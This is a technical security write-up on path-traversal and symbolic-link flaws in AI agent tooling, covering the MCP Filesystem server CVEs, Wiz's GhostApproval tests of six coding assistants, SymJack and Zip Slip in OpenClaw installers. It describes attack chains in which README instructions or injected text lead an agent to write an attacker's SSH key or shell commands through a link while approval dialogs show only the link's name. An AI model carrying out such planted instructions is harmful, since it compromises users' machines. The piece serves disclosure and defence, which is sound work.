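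LibreChat came close to this design in two steps. By late April 2026 it passed each file name from the sandbox through `sanitizeFilename`, which keeps only the last component of the path. This is probably the 0.8.4 fix, although danny-avila's pull request *fix* (2026), which describes the code, doesn't mention the vulnerability. The function stopped the traversal but also shortened `a/b/file.txt` to `file.txt`. In the next session, LibreChat sent files back to the sandbox under their shortened names, so code that looked for the original path failed.

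The pull request, which the project merged on 28 April, separates the two uses of the name. The database label keeps the subfolders so that the next sandbox can recreate them. The name on disk begins with an identifier made by the host, followed by the path with each slash replaced by two underscores. With the identifier `7f3a`, the file `a/b/file.txt` becomes `7f3a__a__b__file.txt`. LibreChat still cleans the label because the sandbox will use it as a path again. If the label is an absolute path or begins with `..` steps, LibreChat keeps only the last component.

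The flattening is essential because putting an identifier in front of an uncleaned name gives no protection if the software then normalises the path. For example, if the name `7f3a__../../../notes.txt` is joined to `/srv/uploads`, its first component, `7f3a__..`, counts as an ordinary directory name. The next `..` cancels that component, the one after it cancels `uploads`, and the file ends up at `/srv/notes.txt`.

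Keeping part of the sandbox's name on disk also caused ordinary bugs, which OpenAI's Codex found when danny-avila asked it to review the change. Flattening a path with several long folder names could produce a file name longer than the 255 characters that many file systems allow. Cleaning also changed `reports 2026/out.csv` to `reports_2026/out.csv`, so if files with both names existed, the later one would have overwritten the earlier one. The final version shortens long names and, when cleaning has altered a name, adds a short code computed from the original. Using only the identifier as the file name would have avoided the length problem on disk. Leaving the label uncleaned would have kept the two reports separate, but the label would have needed cleaning later for the sandbox.

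The same rule suggests a safer download tool for Semantic Kernel. The model would name the sandbox file to download, and the host would decide where to save it. The tool would have no `localFilePath` parameter for an attacker to influence.

The host can't save a coding agent's project files under random identifiers, because a program that loads `src/main.py` won't run if that file has a different name. The agent's software therefore has to accept the requested path and check that it stays inside the workspace.

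## A directory check that failed twice: the MCP Filesystem server

Anthropic's Filesystem server, a program that gives a language model access to files, checked each requested path against a list of allowed directories. Until July 2025 that check had two faults. It compared paths as plain text, so it accepted some neighbouring directories that were not on the list. When it found that a symbolic link led outside the allowed directories, its error handling could discard that result and let the request through.

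### MCP and its file server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An application such as Claude Desktop contains an MCP client. Each tool comes as an MCP server, a program that offers a set of operations to any client. The model's tool calls go through the client to the server. Each application and each tool implements the protocol once, so developers don't need to write a separate connector for every pair.

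Anthropic's reference servers show developers how to build their own, but people also use them as they are. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, put the Filesystem server's downloads at about 2.8 million a month. The server runs on the user's machine under Node.js. Its manual, reproduced on the directory site Glama as *Filesystem MCP Server*, lists tools for reading, writing, editing, moving and searching for files, and for creating and listing directories, but none for creating symbolic links.

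The user names the allowed directories in the client's configuration, and the client passes them to the server at start-up. The restriction to those directories depends entirely on a function called `validatePath`, which the tools call before they access the disk.

### The validation function

Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, reproduces the faulty version. In outline, it worked like this:

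```
validate(requested):
    path = requested, made absolute and normalised
    if path does not start with the text of an allowed directory:
        refuse

    try:
        real = canonicalise(path)
        if real does not start with the text of an allowed directory:
            raise an error
        return real

    on any error:
        parent = canonicalise(the directory containing path)
        if that fails, or parent does not start with
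                the text of an allowed directory:
            refuse
        return path
```

The first test deals with `..` and absolute names, and the second with symbolic links. The last part is for files that don't exist yet.

The overall design is sound. The tool opens the path that the function returns, so when canonicalisation succeeds, the tool uses the location that the function checked.

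### First fault: comparing paths as text

The first fault, CVE-2025-53110, arose because the server compared paths with JavaScript's `startsWith`, which tests whether one string begins with another, regardless of where a directory name ends. In Beber's example, the allowed directory is `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, but the server also accepted `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate directory beside it. The second test made the same comparison on the canonical path, so it didn't catch the mistake.

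If Sam allows only `/work/a`, the text comparison accepts anything in `/work` whose name begins with the letter a:

| Path | Text begins with `/work/a` | First two components are `work` and `a` |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/a` | yes | yes |
| `/work/a/notes.txt` | yes | yes |
| `/work/archive/notes.txt` | yes | no |
| `/work/a.txt` | yes | no |
| `/work/b/notes.txt` | no | no |

The fault exposed only siblings of the allowed directory whose names began with its name, but such siblings are common because people often name a copy or an old version by adding to the original name. The security blog Embrace The Red found the same fault independently, and its post *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of `/mnt/finance/data` and `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. A user who shared the first would also have shared the second, even if no attacker had set up the directories.

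Judging from the code, the server would not have created a new sibling directory. If `/work/archive` didn't exist, the function would then have checked its parent, `/work`, which does not begin with `/work/a`. But the model could read, overwrite and create files inside a sibling that already existed.

A correct text comparison accepts a path if it equals the allowed directory or begins with that directory plus a separator, here `/work/a/`. The code has to add the separator because Node's `path.resolve` strips a trailing slash. Without the equality test, the model couldn't list the workspace itself. The root directory needs separate treatment because adding a separator to `/` gives `//`. No normalised path begins with `//`, so a server that allowed the whole disk would refuse every file. Another MCP server, whose code Glama also reproduces, has a branch for this case and one for Windows drive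 roots such as `C:\`.

The alternative is to split both paths into components and compare them one by one, which avoids the special case for the root. Python's `pathlib` does this in its `is_relative_to` method. The *path_security* module in Model Context Protocol's official Python kit for building servers canonicalises the base directory and the requested path, then calls that method. Canonicalising must come first because the unresolved path `/work/a/../b/notes.txt` also has `work` and `a` as its first two components.

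### Second fault: a refusal handled as a missing file

The second fault, CVE-2025-53109, was in the error handling. Suppose the workspace contains a symbolic link called `todo.txt` that points to Sam's shell start-up file, `/home/sam/.bashrc`, and the model asks to write to `todo.txt`. The path `/work/a/todo.txt` passes the first test. Canonicalising it gives `/home/sam/.bashrc`, which is outside the workspace, so the function correctly raises an error.

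But the function raises that error inside the `try` block, whose handler catches every error. The handler is meant for new files, so it treats the refusal as if `todo.txt` didn't exist. It checks the parent, `/work/a`, finds it on the list and returns `/work/a/todo.txt`. The tool writes to that path, the kernel follows the link, and the text ends up in `.bashrc`.

Like PraisonAI, the server failed open. PraisonAI had skipped the comparison, whereas this server completed it and got the right result, then lost that result because its code signalled a forbidden file in the same way as a missing one. Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar fallback.

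Judging from the code, the bypass probably worked only if the link was the last component of the path. If `docs` points to Sam's home directory, a request for `docs/notes.txt` makes the handler check `/work/a/docs`, which canonicalises to `/home/sam`, and the server refuses. A second catch-all handler replaces the real error with the incorrect "Parent directory does not exist", but this does no harm because the request is still refused. However, a request for `docs` alone would pass, and the model could list the names of everything in Sam's home directory.

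An attacker also had to get a link onto the disk without the server's help. A cloned project or a shared directory can contain one. In Beber's first demonstration, an unprivileged user on the same machine created a directory whose name began with the allowed directory's name and placed a link in it to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may run commands as an administrator. Claude, running for a privileged user, then read the file through the link. On a personal laptop where the server runs under an ordinary account, the kernel would normally block that read.

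The second demonstration needed fewer privileges. Beber pointed a link at a new file in the user's Launch Agents folder, where macOS looks for programs to start at login, and had Claude write the file. The Calculator opened at the next login, but the file could have run any other command instead, as with the start-up files on Linux and Windows.

During the tests, Claude worked in a directory, then checked its list of allowed directories and noticed that this one wasn't on it. It commented that this might be a security vulnerability. A model that notices unauthorized access may help a user find the fault, but the server still needs a working check.

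### Checking the path of a file that doesn't exist yet

The catch-all handler allowed the server to create files, because Node's `realpath` raises an error when a file doesn't exist. A server can instead check which error occurred. It should run the code for new files after `ENOENT`, which means the file is missing, but not after `EACCES`, which means permission was denied. A third-party server written in Go, again in a copy on Glama, checks the parent directory after a "does not exist" error and returns every other error to the caller.

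This is still not enough, because a dangling link produces the same error. If the server then checks only the parent directory, the write can create the link's target outside the workspace. OpenClaw's revised patch tool appears to have had the same gap.

Beber's Launch Agent demonstration probably used the same route. The target was a new file, so `realpath` would have failed before the server could compare the target with its list. If the server had separated refusals from other errors, it would have blocked the read of `/etc/sudoers` but still allowed this write.

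The server can tell a new file from a broken link with `lstat`, a call that examines a directory entry without following it. If nothing has the requested name, the file is new. If a link has that name, the server can refuse the request. A small file plug-in on the site of LM Studio, an application for running models locally, reports broken links as a separate error for this reason. Python's `resolve` method can also catch these links. By default it follows a link to its target even if the target doesn't exist, so `path_security` would find that the target is outside the allowed directory and raise an error.

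A version of the function with these repairs could look like this:

```
validate(requested):
    path = requested, made absolute and normalised
    try to canonicalise path

    if that succeeded:
        target = the result
    else if the error was "does not exist"
            and no entry, not even a link, has this name:
        parent = canonicalise(the directory containing path)
        if that fails:
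            refuse
        target = parent + the last component of path
    else:
        refuse

    if target is an allowed directory, or inside one by components:
        return target
    refuse
```

The function now makes the comparison once, at the end and outside any error handler, so no handler can catch a refusal and allow access anyway. For a new file, it returns the parent's real location with the new name added, whereas the faulty version returned the path it had failed to resolve.

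Like the original, this version rejects `reports/2026/q1.txt` if `reports` doesn't exist. To allow it, the server can walk up the path to the nearest directory that exists, canonicalise that directory and add the missing components back. It has to test each missing level for a dangling link on the way up. The components it adds back contain no `..`, because normalising has already removed any.

### The patch and the published records

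Beber discovered both faults and reported them to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released the patch on 1 July. The source code was public throughout, and the blog Embrace The Red found the prefix fault in a quick review. When the blog reported it on 1 June, Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the issue. CISA's assessment of 2 July, included in the link fault's CVE record (GCVE, 2025), lists no known exploitation.

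According to Embrace The Red, the fix for the prefix fault was part of a large rewrite to support roots, an MCP feature that lets a client specify which directories a server should work in. MCP doesn't enforce roots, so each server still needs its own containment check. In the Filesystem server, roots from the client replace all the directories given at start-up. If a user lists one narrow directory at start-up but the client sends the whole project folder as a root, the server may therefore have access to the whole project.

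Later code for the server, in another file on Glama, canonicalises the allowed directories at start-up. A check that resolves links in the requested path has to do the same to the directory it compares against. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a file in an allowed `/tmp/project` would otherwise appear to be outside it. If the lookup fails, the code falls back on the normalised path, which resembles the old mistake. The server then stops if it can't find the directory, so this fallback is probably harmless.

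The server also changed how it writes files. In the code shown in Glama's *Write File*, the server first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if anything, including a symbolic link, already has that name. If the name is taken, the server writes the text to a temporary file in the same directory and renames it over the existing entry. If `validatePath` ever let `todo.txt` through again, the rename would replace the link and leave `.bashrc` untouched.

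The same method protects files outside the workspace from writes through hard links. Renaming gives the name inside the workspace a new inode, so the outside file keeps its old content. Outside files can still be read through a hard link. Judging from the code, the temporary file gets default permissions, so a script that the model rewrites may no longer be executable. Another process could still replace a parent directory with a symbolic link after the check.

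Published severity scores for the link fault differ. Beber scored it 8.4 and the prefix fault 7.3, in a post that the vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), on the prefix fault, and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), on the link fault, both give 7.3 on CVSS 4.0, with identical ratings. Beber's ranking is easier to defend, because a link could lead to any file the user could open, whereas the prefix fault reached only certain neighbouring paths. The shared ratings are also odd because they record effects on the confidentiality and integrity of other systems but none on the server's, although both faults made it possible to read and change files the server should have protected.

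The version numbers also conflict. Beber and the text of both advisories describe versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected. The CVE records, including OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), give 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01, so the sources disagree about whether 0.6.3 is safe. The link fault's record also lists every version below 2025.7.01 as affected, which, taken literally, includes 0.6.4, the version it recommends as a fix. The advisories avoid this overlap by starting their second range at 2025.1.14, apparently where the project began to number its releases by date. Users can avoid the uncertainty by installing 2025.7.1 or later.

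### Network-AI and other file servers

The prefix fault reappeared almost a year later in Network-AI, a Node.js framework for coordinating several agents. GitLab's *GHSA-jvcm-f35g-w78p* (2026), dated 19 June, describes a sandbox check that also accepted sibling directories whose names began with the sandbox directory's name. The code in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53788 · Npm · Network-Ai* (2026) normalises the requested path and then uses `startsWith` to test whether it begins with the sandbox's path, as Anthropic's server had done. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-58481.

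The advisory confirms that an agent could read and list files in such a sibling directory, and Network-AI approves reads automatically by default. Writes were possible only if the surrounding application approved them automatically or called the file-writing code directly. This explains the moderate CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5, which reflects only the loss of confidentiality.

Version 5.12.2 fixes the fault by requiring the path to equal the base directory or to begin with it plus a separator, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-58481 Detail*. The maintainer applied the same check to the list of blocked paths, where the old comparison could block too much. For example, a block on `/srv/app` would also have blocked `/srv/app-docs`. The maintainer ran 3,269 tests on the fixed version, so the project had plenty of tests, but catching this fault requires one with a sibling directory whose name begins with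 the sandbox's name.

The function in the advisory never canonicalises the path. Unless other code in Network-AI does so, a symbolic link inside the sandbox would still get past the corrected comparison. NVD's *CVE-2025-67366 Detail* describes a similar fault in version 0.5.8 of `@sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp`, another MCP file server. The server checked the path before resolving links, and the function that read the file then followed them.

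Eve, an automated security researcher, found a subtler version of the problem in September 2026 in `files-stdio-mcp-server`, a small project that is meant to confine the model to certain directories. Its check resolves links, and the server refused when Eve requested an outside file through a linked directory. But a text search of the whole workspace returned the content of the same file, because the search tool checked only the directory where the search began and then followed links in the subdirectories. Eve also examined Anthropic's server and found that it now checks the real path of every entry during a search.

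## Symbolic links in a cloned repository: six coding assistants in 2026

To exploit the link fault in the MCP Filesystem server, an attacker first had to get a symbolic link onto the user's disk. Git, the version control system most software projects use, makes this easy because it stores symbolic links with a project's files and recreates them when someone clones the project. A cloned project can contain what looks like a local settings file but is a link to a file in the user's home directory.

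In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants would write through a symbolic link in a cloned repository. Three asked for approval but displayed the link's name instead of its target. Two wrote the file first and then offered to undo the change, and one wrote without asking at all.

### How a clone delivers a link

Each entry in a Git project has a mode, a number that records what kind of file it is. A symbolic link has mode 120000, and its content is the target path. When Git checks out the project, it creates a link to that path, even if the path leads outside the project. Links also have ordinary uses, such as when developers make `CLAUDE.md` a link to `AGENTS.md` so that different agents read the same instructions.

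Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), a study of a similar attack, notes that cloning recreates symbolic links without special privileges on macOS and Linux, but needs Developer Mode or an administrator's terminal to do so on Windows. If Git can't create a link, it writes a small text file that contains the target path but doesn't redirect to it.

The kernel doesn't expand `~` inside a link, so an attacker also has to guess either the victim's account name, to write a full path, or where the victim put the project, to write a relative one. This makes an attack on strangers less reliable than a demonstration on the researcher's own machine, though build servers tend to use predictable names and locations.

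Git can't record hard links, so a cloned project can't include any. Canonicalising a path is therefore enough to reveal any redirection that came with the project.

### The GhostApproval tests

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a test repository containing a symbolic link and a README. The link, named `project_settings.json`, points to the user's `authorized_keys` file. The README contains instructions to add a line to `project_settings.json`, and that line is the attacker's SSH key. The user then asks the assistant to set up the workspace or follow the README. In a second version, the link points to `~/.zshrc`, the Z shell's start-up file, so the attack also works on a machine that doesn't accept SSH connections.

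Suppose Sam clones this second version into `/work/a`. The model reads the README and calls its editing tool with the path `project_settings.json`. The agent's software joins the name to the workspace path to get `/work/a/project_settings.json`, which appears to be inside the workspace, and shows the link's name in the approval dialog. Sam approves, the software opens the path, and the kernel follows the link to `/home/sam/.zshrc`, with no error at any step.

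In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model detected the redirection and described `project_settings.json` in its reasoning as "actually a zsh configuration file", but the edit confirmation dialog showed only the name `project_settings.json`. Wiz found the same mismatch in Amazon Q Developer and Augment, where the model identified the link or its target but the write still went ahead.

The dialog probably omitted the model's observation because ordinary software builds the dialog from the path in the tool call. Asking the model to write the warning would be a poor fix, since a model following an attacker's instructions might leave it out.

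Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked the user before writing, but showed the link's name instead of its target. Cursor's request was a view of the proposed changes with a button to accept them. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote to the disk first. Windsurf then showed "Accept" and "Reject" buttons that looked like a request for permission, although the key was already in `authorized_keys`.

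Augment showed no dialog for reading or writing. In the reading test, the link `config.json` pointed to a file of fake AWS credentials outside the project. When the researchers asked whether the project contained any AWS keys, the agent followed the link and reported the key in the chat.

| Product | What the user saw | Versions affected | CVE | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Undo button after the write | Language server before 1.69.0 | CVE-2026-12958 | 1.69.0, deployed 27 May 2026 |
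| Claude Code | Dialog with the link's name | 2.1.42, according to Wiz | None | Report rejected; later versions warn |
| Cursor | Proposed changes under the link's name | Before 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 | 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Dialog with the link's name | No range given; Wiz names 1.19.6 | Pending in July 2026 | Deployed 22 May 2026 |
| Augment | Nothing | 0.754.3 | None | None by July 2026 |
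| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | 1.9566 tested | None | None by July 2026 |

SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so one of the six products belongs to the researchers' parent company. Wiz rated that product's fault critical, which doesn't suggest leniency. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

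### The state of the fixes

One update covers every version of Amazon Q because its plug-ins share a language server, a background program that does the work for the code editor. The server normally updates itself. For users whose network blocks the update, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the affected plug-ins: Visual Studio Code before 2.20, JetBrains before 4.3, Eclipse before 2.7.4 and Visual Studio before 1.94.0.0. Users who can't upgrade have no workaround.

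The date of Cursor's fix is less clear. Wiz says Cursor released it on 5 June. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), an account by the security company Cato Networks, reports the same flaw and says Cursor 3.0 came out on 2 April. According to Ravia, Cursor confirmed only on 1 June that this version included the link fix. Users who kept up to date may therefore have had the fix for almost three months before the public CVE record appeared on 25 June.

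MITRE's record *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes a check that failed open. When Cursor could not canonicalise a path, it used the unresolved path and wrote without approval. In Ravia's attack, text from a web search or an MCP server could lead the agent to create the link itself and then write through it, so the attack didn't need a malicious repository. A check made only when the user clones a project would miss such a link.

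INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the Cursor flaw 9.3 on CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 on version 3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) scores the Amazon Q flaw 8.5 on CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 on version 3. Cursor's higher scores are based on an attack over the network that requires no action by the user, whereas AWS describes a user opening a malicious workspace. The difference is weak evidence of which product was safer in Wiz's test, where Cursor at least asked before writing.

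Neither Augment nor Windsurf had a fix as of July 2026, the latest published status. Wiz reported the first Augment fault on 12 February, and Augment acknowledged it on 24 February. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, received its report on 2 March but acknowledged it only on 23 June. Wiz lists both fixes as in progress but says that neither company sent a further update before publication. The Hacker News advised people not to use either product on repositories they don't trust, which is still sensible unless a later release explicitly lists a fix.

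### Whether an approval counts as consent

Anthropic answered Wiz's report within a day. It said the scenario "falls outside our current threat model" and closed the ticket as "informative". It reasoned that a user must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts a session there, and that the user in Wiz's test had also approved the edit. On this view, the user was responsible for the result.

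Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. A user who approves an edit to `project_settings.json` has not approved the edit to `authorized_keys` that actually takes place. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question, but notes that "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, though its own table shows that three of the six had done so.

There is a further argument for Anthropic's position. Users who ask an agent to set up an unfamiliar project often let it install packages and run build scripts, and without a sandbox, any of those could rewrite `.zshrc` even with no symbolic link. If the user has already trusted a malicious project, an accurate dialog blocks only one of several routes of attack. Other companies have made the same argument. When Adversa AI reported its own link attack in May 2026, Google declined the report on its Gemini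 command-line tool as a case of users attacking themselves, although it fixed Antigravity after Wiz's report. OpenAI closed the report on its Codex tool because the user approves the command.

But trust in a directory doesn't usually extend to the rest of the disk. If it did, the software would have no reason to prompt the user about individual writes. The AWS bulletin also covers a second flaw, CVE-2026-12957, which let a project run commands automatically. AWS classed it as a vulnerability even though the user had to trust the workspace first.

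A project can also become unsafe after a user has had good reason to trust it. An attacker using a colleague's stolen account may add a link to the project, and the user's next update then brings that link into the workspace. A researcher raised this example in a later dispute with Anthropic over Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송태섭, 2026) covered the dispute for the Korean news site Wikitree on 17 November. In the researcher's test, the extension requested approval to write `test.txt` in `./helpdocs` without showing that `./helpdocs` was a link to a directory outside the project.

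According to the researcher, Anthropic replied that the approval dialog is a sufficient safeguard and that the details it shows are not part of the security control. This goes further than Anthropic's answer to Wiz. If the path in the dialog has no security function, a user has little basis for deciding which writes to approve. The researcher said version 2.1.322 of the extension still showed only the link's path, although the command-line version of Claude Code already showed the target.

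Wiz seems right about what the dialog should display. Whether an inaccurate dialog counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what a company's reporting programme covers, and Anthropic can reasonably exclude the problem from its programme and still fix it. Anthropic did fix it in the command-line tool, though the companies disagree about when.

### When Claude Code began to warn

Wiz lists version 2.1.42 of Claude Code as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. When Wiz asked whether the change was related to its report, Anthropic at first declined to comment. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning in the dialog for edits and writes had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic described the warning as hardening that followed an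 internal review and said the earlier refusal to comment was an automatic reply.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a warning added in 2.1.32 should also have been in 2.1.42. The warning may not have appeared for every kind of link or target, or Wiz may have tested an older version and listed the version that was current when it wrote the report. Neither company has explained the difference.

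Adversa AI gives a third date. It compared Claude Code 2.1.128 with 2.1.129 and found new warnings in the later version. Its test used a shell command to copy a file, whereas Anthropic's statement was about the dialog for edits and writes, so both can be correct. The new warnings were incomplete. For a link to `.mcp.json`, the file that configures a project's tool servers, version 2.1.129 warned about a sensitive file but still displayed the link's path. For a link to an SSH key, `.ssh/` appeared only in the option to always allow access to that directory, which a user who clicked the ordinary "Yes" could easily miss.

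### Other findings on links

In September 2025, before Wiz found this weakness across several products, Lee and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST found it in nearly all the agents they tested. At least two of those agents were stricter about paths openly outside the workspace than about paths that led outside through a symbolic link.

A symbolic link can also arrive in a Git submodule, which is a second repository nested inside the first and often maintained by someone else. A user who trusts the main project may never look at the submodule. In the KAIST study, Lee and colleagues point out that a malicious submodule could combine links with instructions hidden in file names.

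None of the 15 issues in the study's list of disclosures is about links. The list leaves out reports that the companies dismissed as intended behaviour, and some of those may have been about links. If so, several companies had the same dispute in private before Wiz and Anthropic did.

Adversa AI's attack instead used a shell command to write to the disk. Instructions in the project led the agent to request a command that copied one apparent video file over another. The second file was a symbolic link to the agent's own configuration, which the agent loaded at its next start. The attack worked on six tools, including GitHub's Copilot, xAI's Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex, which were not in Wiz's study. It needed no click from anyone on build servers that trust their workspace and approve tool calls automatically.

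Several products have since fixed faults in how they handle symbolic links. Before version 0.225.9, the agent in Zed, another code editor, could follow links in a project to read and write files outside it, according to the vulnerability database Vulners. Claude Code has had a series of such fixes. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) both describe a flaw in which rules denying access to a file did not apply when Claude Code reached it through a link.

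In a third case, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.64, two parts of Claude Code could together write outside the workspace without approval, though neither could do so alone. GCVE explains that a command inside the sandbox could create a link to an outside location, and the part of the program outside the sandbox would then write through it without asking. Jha, in *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, describes a later check-to-use race on macOS that let a process inside the sandbox redirect an edit to a file other than the one the permission system had approved. rulestack (2026), in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox*, identifies this fault as CVE-2026-88968.

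Anthropic's treatment of these faults is consistent with its answer to Wiz. It accepted reports as vulnerabilities when the user had forbidden the access or had no chance to decide on a write outside the repository, but not when the user had clicked "Yes" in a dialog that named the link.

### Remedies

Users can partly protect themselves. Before approving an edit, they can run `realpath` on the path in the dialog, as the researcher in the VS Code dispute recommends. Before starting an agent, they can find a project's links by running `git ls-files -s` and looking for entries with the mode 120000. After working in an unfamiliar project, they can check when `~/.zshrc` and `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` last changed, since `git status` won't show changes to files outside the project. These checks are tedious, and few people will make them for every edit.

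Fixes in the agent's software are more reliable. Wiz recommends that the agent resolve links before displaying the dialog, warn when the real path is outside the workspace, and never write before the user approves.

If the software resolves the path first, the permission rules and the dialog both use the real path. If the path can't be resolved, because the link is dangling or the software lacks permission to read a directory, the software should refuse the write. Adversa AI adds that shell commands such as `cp` need the same treatment as the agent's own file tools. This is hard because the software has to work out which files a command will write from the command's text, which may not name them if the command runs a script. A sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace is better protection for commands, provided the agent's file tools don't then follow a link that a command has created.

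The dialog should always show the real target, even when it is inside the workspace. In several versions of Adversa AI's attack, the link led to a configuration file in the same project, so a warning limited to outside paths would not have appeared. GitHub's Copilot warned only about links that led outside, and its warning did not name the resolved target. Some files also need stricter rules wherever they are. Anthropic (2026) says in its June release notes that Claude Code now asks before writing to certain protected files, even in the mode that accepts edits automatically. The only exception is the mode that bypasses permissions. Such a rule protects a file from this attack only if the software checks the resolved path against its list of protected files.

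Finally, the software should write only after the user approves. An undo button can restore a file's old content, but by then an attacker may have logged in with the new key, or a new terminal may have run the changed start-up file.

Asking the user before writing a file leaves an interval between the check and the write, and the user may take a minute to answer. Another process could replace a directory with a link in that time. The software should therefore resolve the path again after the user approves, and ask again if the result has changed. This shortens the interval but doesn't remove it, so the software also needs to refuse links when it opens the file.

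## Archives that unpack outside their folder: skills and plugins in OpenClaw

A ZIP or tar file stores a name for every file in it. Git rejects `..` as a file name, but these formats allow it in names, so a program that doesn't check them can write files outside the intended folder. In February and March 2026 OpenClaw, the agent with the faulty patch tool, fixed a series of these faults in the commands that install skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a particular task. A plugin adds code to OpenClaw.

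### Entry names and the extraction loop

An archive is a list of entries, each with a name, details such as size and date, and usually the contents of a file. The name is a relative path such as `images/logo.png`, so the program that unpacks the archive can recreate the folders. Entries can also be links, which cause separate problems in Python's `tarfile` module.

Whoever makes an archive chooses the file names in it. Ordinary archive tools usually don't let a user add a name containing `..`, but Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* notes that the ZIP specification allows such names and they are easy to create with the right tools.

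The simplest extraction loop trusts every name:

```
for each entry in the archive:
    target = destination joined to the entry's name
    write the entry's contents to target
```

Suppose Sam unpacks an archive with two entries, `main.js` and `../../b/notes.txt`, into `/work/a/chart`. The loop writes the first to `/work/a/chart/main.js`, as intended. For the second, it produces the path `/work/a/chart/../../b/notes.txt`. The two `..` parts lead up to `/work`, so the kernel writes the file to `/work/b/notes.txt`, replacing any file already there.

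A correct loop needs one more step:

```
for each entry in the archive:
    target = destination joined to the entry's name, then normalised
    if target is not inside destination, by components:
        stop with an error
    write the entry's contents to target
```

The second entry now normalises to `/work/b/notes.txt`, which is not inside `/work/a/chart`, so the loop stops before writing it, but it has already written `main.js`. To avoid leaving a partly extracted archive on the disk, a program has to check all the names before it extracts anything.

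This check examines only the text of the path. That is enough when the destination is a new, empty folder and the archive contains no links.

### Zip Slip

Snyk, a security company, gave the fault its common name on 5 June 2018. Snyk's *Behind the disclosure* (2018) acknowledges that the fault was decades old and says the company named it because it turned up so often. More than half of the first Java, JavaScript and Go libraries the team examined didn't check entry names. The team eventually counted 12 vulnerable libraries.

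Java was the worst affected. It had classes for reading ZIP files but no single call that unpacked one, so developers wrote their own loops or copied them from Stack Overflow, where almost all the answers Snyk found were vulnerable. Python's `zipfile` module has a safe `extractall()` call, and Snyk found many secure Python projects, although Python's `tarfile` module was vulnerable. The contrast suggests that a safe default in a widely used library prevents more faults than advising developers to check the file names in archives.

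Snyk's *Public Disclosure of a Critical Arbitrary File Overwrite Vulnerability* (2018) said that Zip Slip affected thousands of projects. The company later qualified this, saying that thousands of applications contained the vulnerable code but not all were necessarily exploitable. If a vulnerable application only unpacks archives made by its own developers, an outsider has no way to exploit the bug. An agent that installs other people's skills is much more exposed, because an outsider may have made the archives it unpacks.

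### Unchecked names in OpenClaw's installers

Two advisories cover entry names in OpenClaw. GCVE's *GHSA-V892-HWPG-JWQP* (2026), which is also CVE-2026-28486, describes a fault in four commands:

- `openclaw skills install`
- `openclaw hooks install`, for scripts that run when certain events occur
- `openclaw plugins install`
- `openclaw signal install`, which fetches a program for the messaging service Signal

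To trigger the fault, a user had to run one of these on an untrusted archive, either a local file or a download. Receiving a message did not trigger it. If the user installed a malicious archive, it could write any file that the user could write.

OSV's *GHSA-p25h-9q54-ffvw* (2026) covers how OpenClaw extracted tar files. The plugin and hook installers both used a function called `extractArchive()`, which called a Node.js library with `tar.x({ cwd: destDir })`. This call set the destination folder, but `extractArchive()` did not itself reject absolute names or names containing `..`.

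Neither advisory covers the unpacking tools' built-in protection. The Node library and the common versions of `unzip` and `tar` refuse or remove `..` by default. The exposure may therefore have been smaller than the advisories suggest, though relying on another program's defaults without a check is fragile.

OpenClaw's commit *fix(security): harden archive extraction (#16203)* fixed both faults in version 2026.2.14. Previously, the skill installer unpacked archives with the system's `unzip` and `tar` programs. The commit switched ZIP files and gzip-compressed tar files to OpenClaw's shared extractor. The installer still used `tar` for bzip2-compressed tar files, but it first listed the entries and refused the whole archive if it found a bad name or a link.

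OpenClaw's bzip2 code also checks each name again after stripping its first component. Many archives put everything in one outer folder, so an installer can strip that component and turn `package/hello.txt` into `hello.txt`. The name `a/../b.txt` normalises to `b.txt`, which looks harmless, but `tar` strips the first component from the original name and leaves `../b.txt`. Without the second check, the file would end up one level above the destination.

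OpenClaw unpacked bzip2 archives through a separate route. GitLab's *GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227* (3 March 2026) reports that these archives could therefore avoid the shared extractor's block on special entries and its limit on total unpacked size. A crafted archive could disrupt the machine during a skill installation.

### A folder named by the plugin

OpenClaw had already fixed a related fault in version 2026.2.1. The plugin's declared name determined the destination folder, so a plugin could unpack outside its folder even if every entry name in the archive was harmless.

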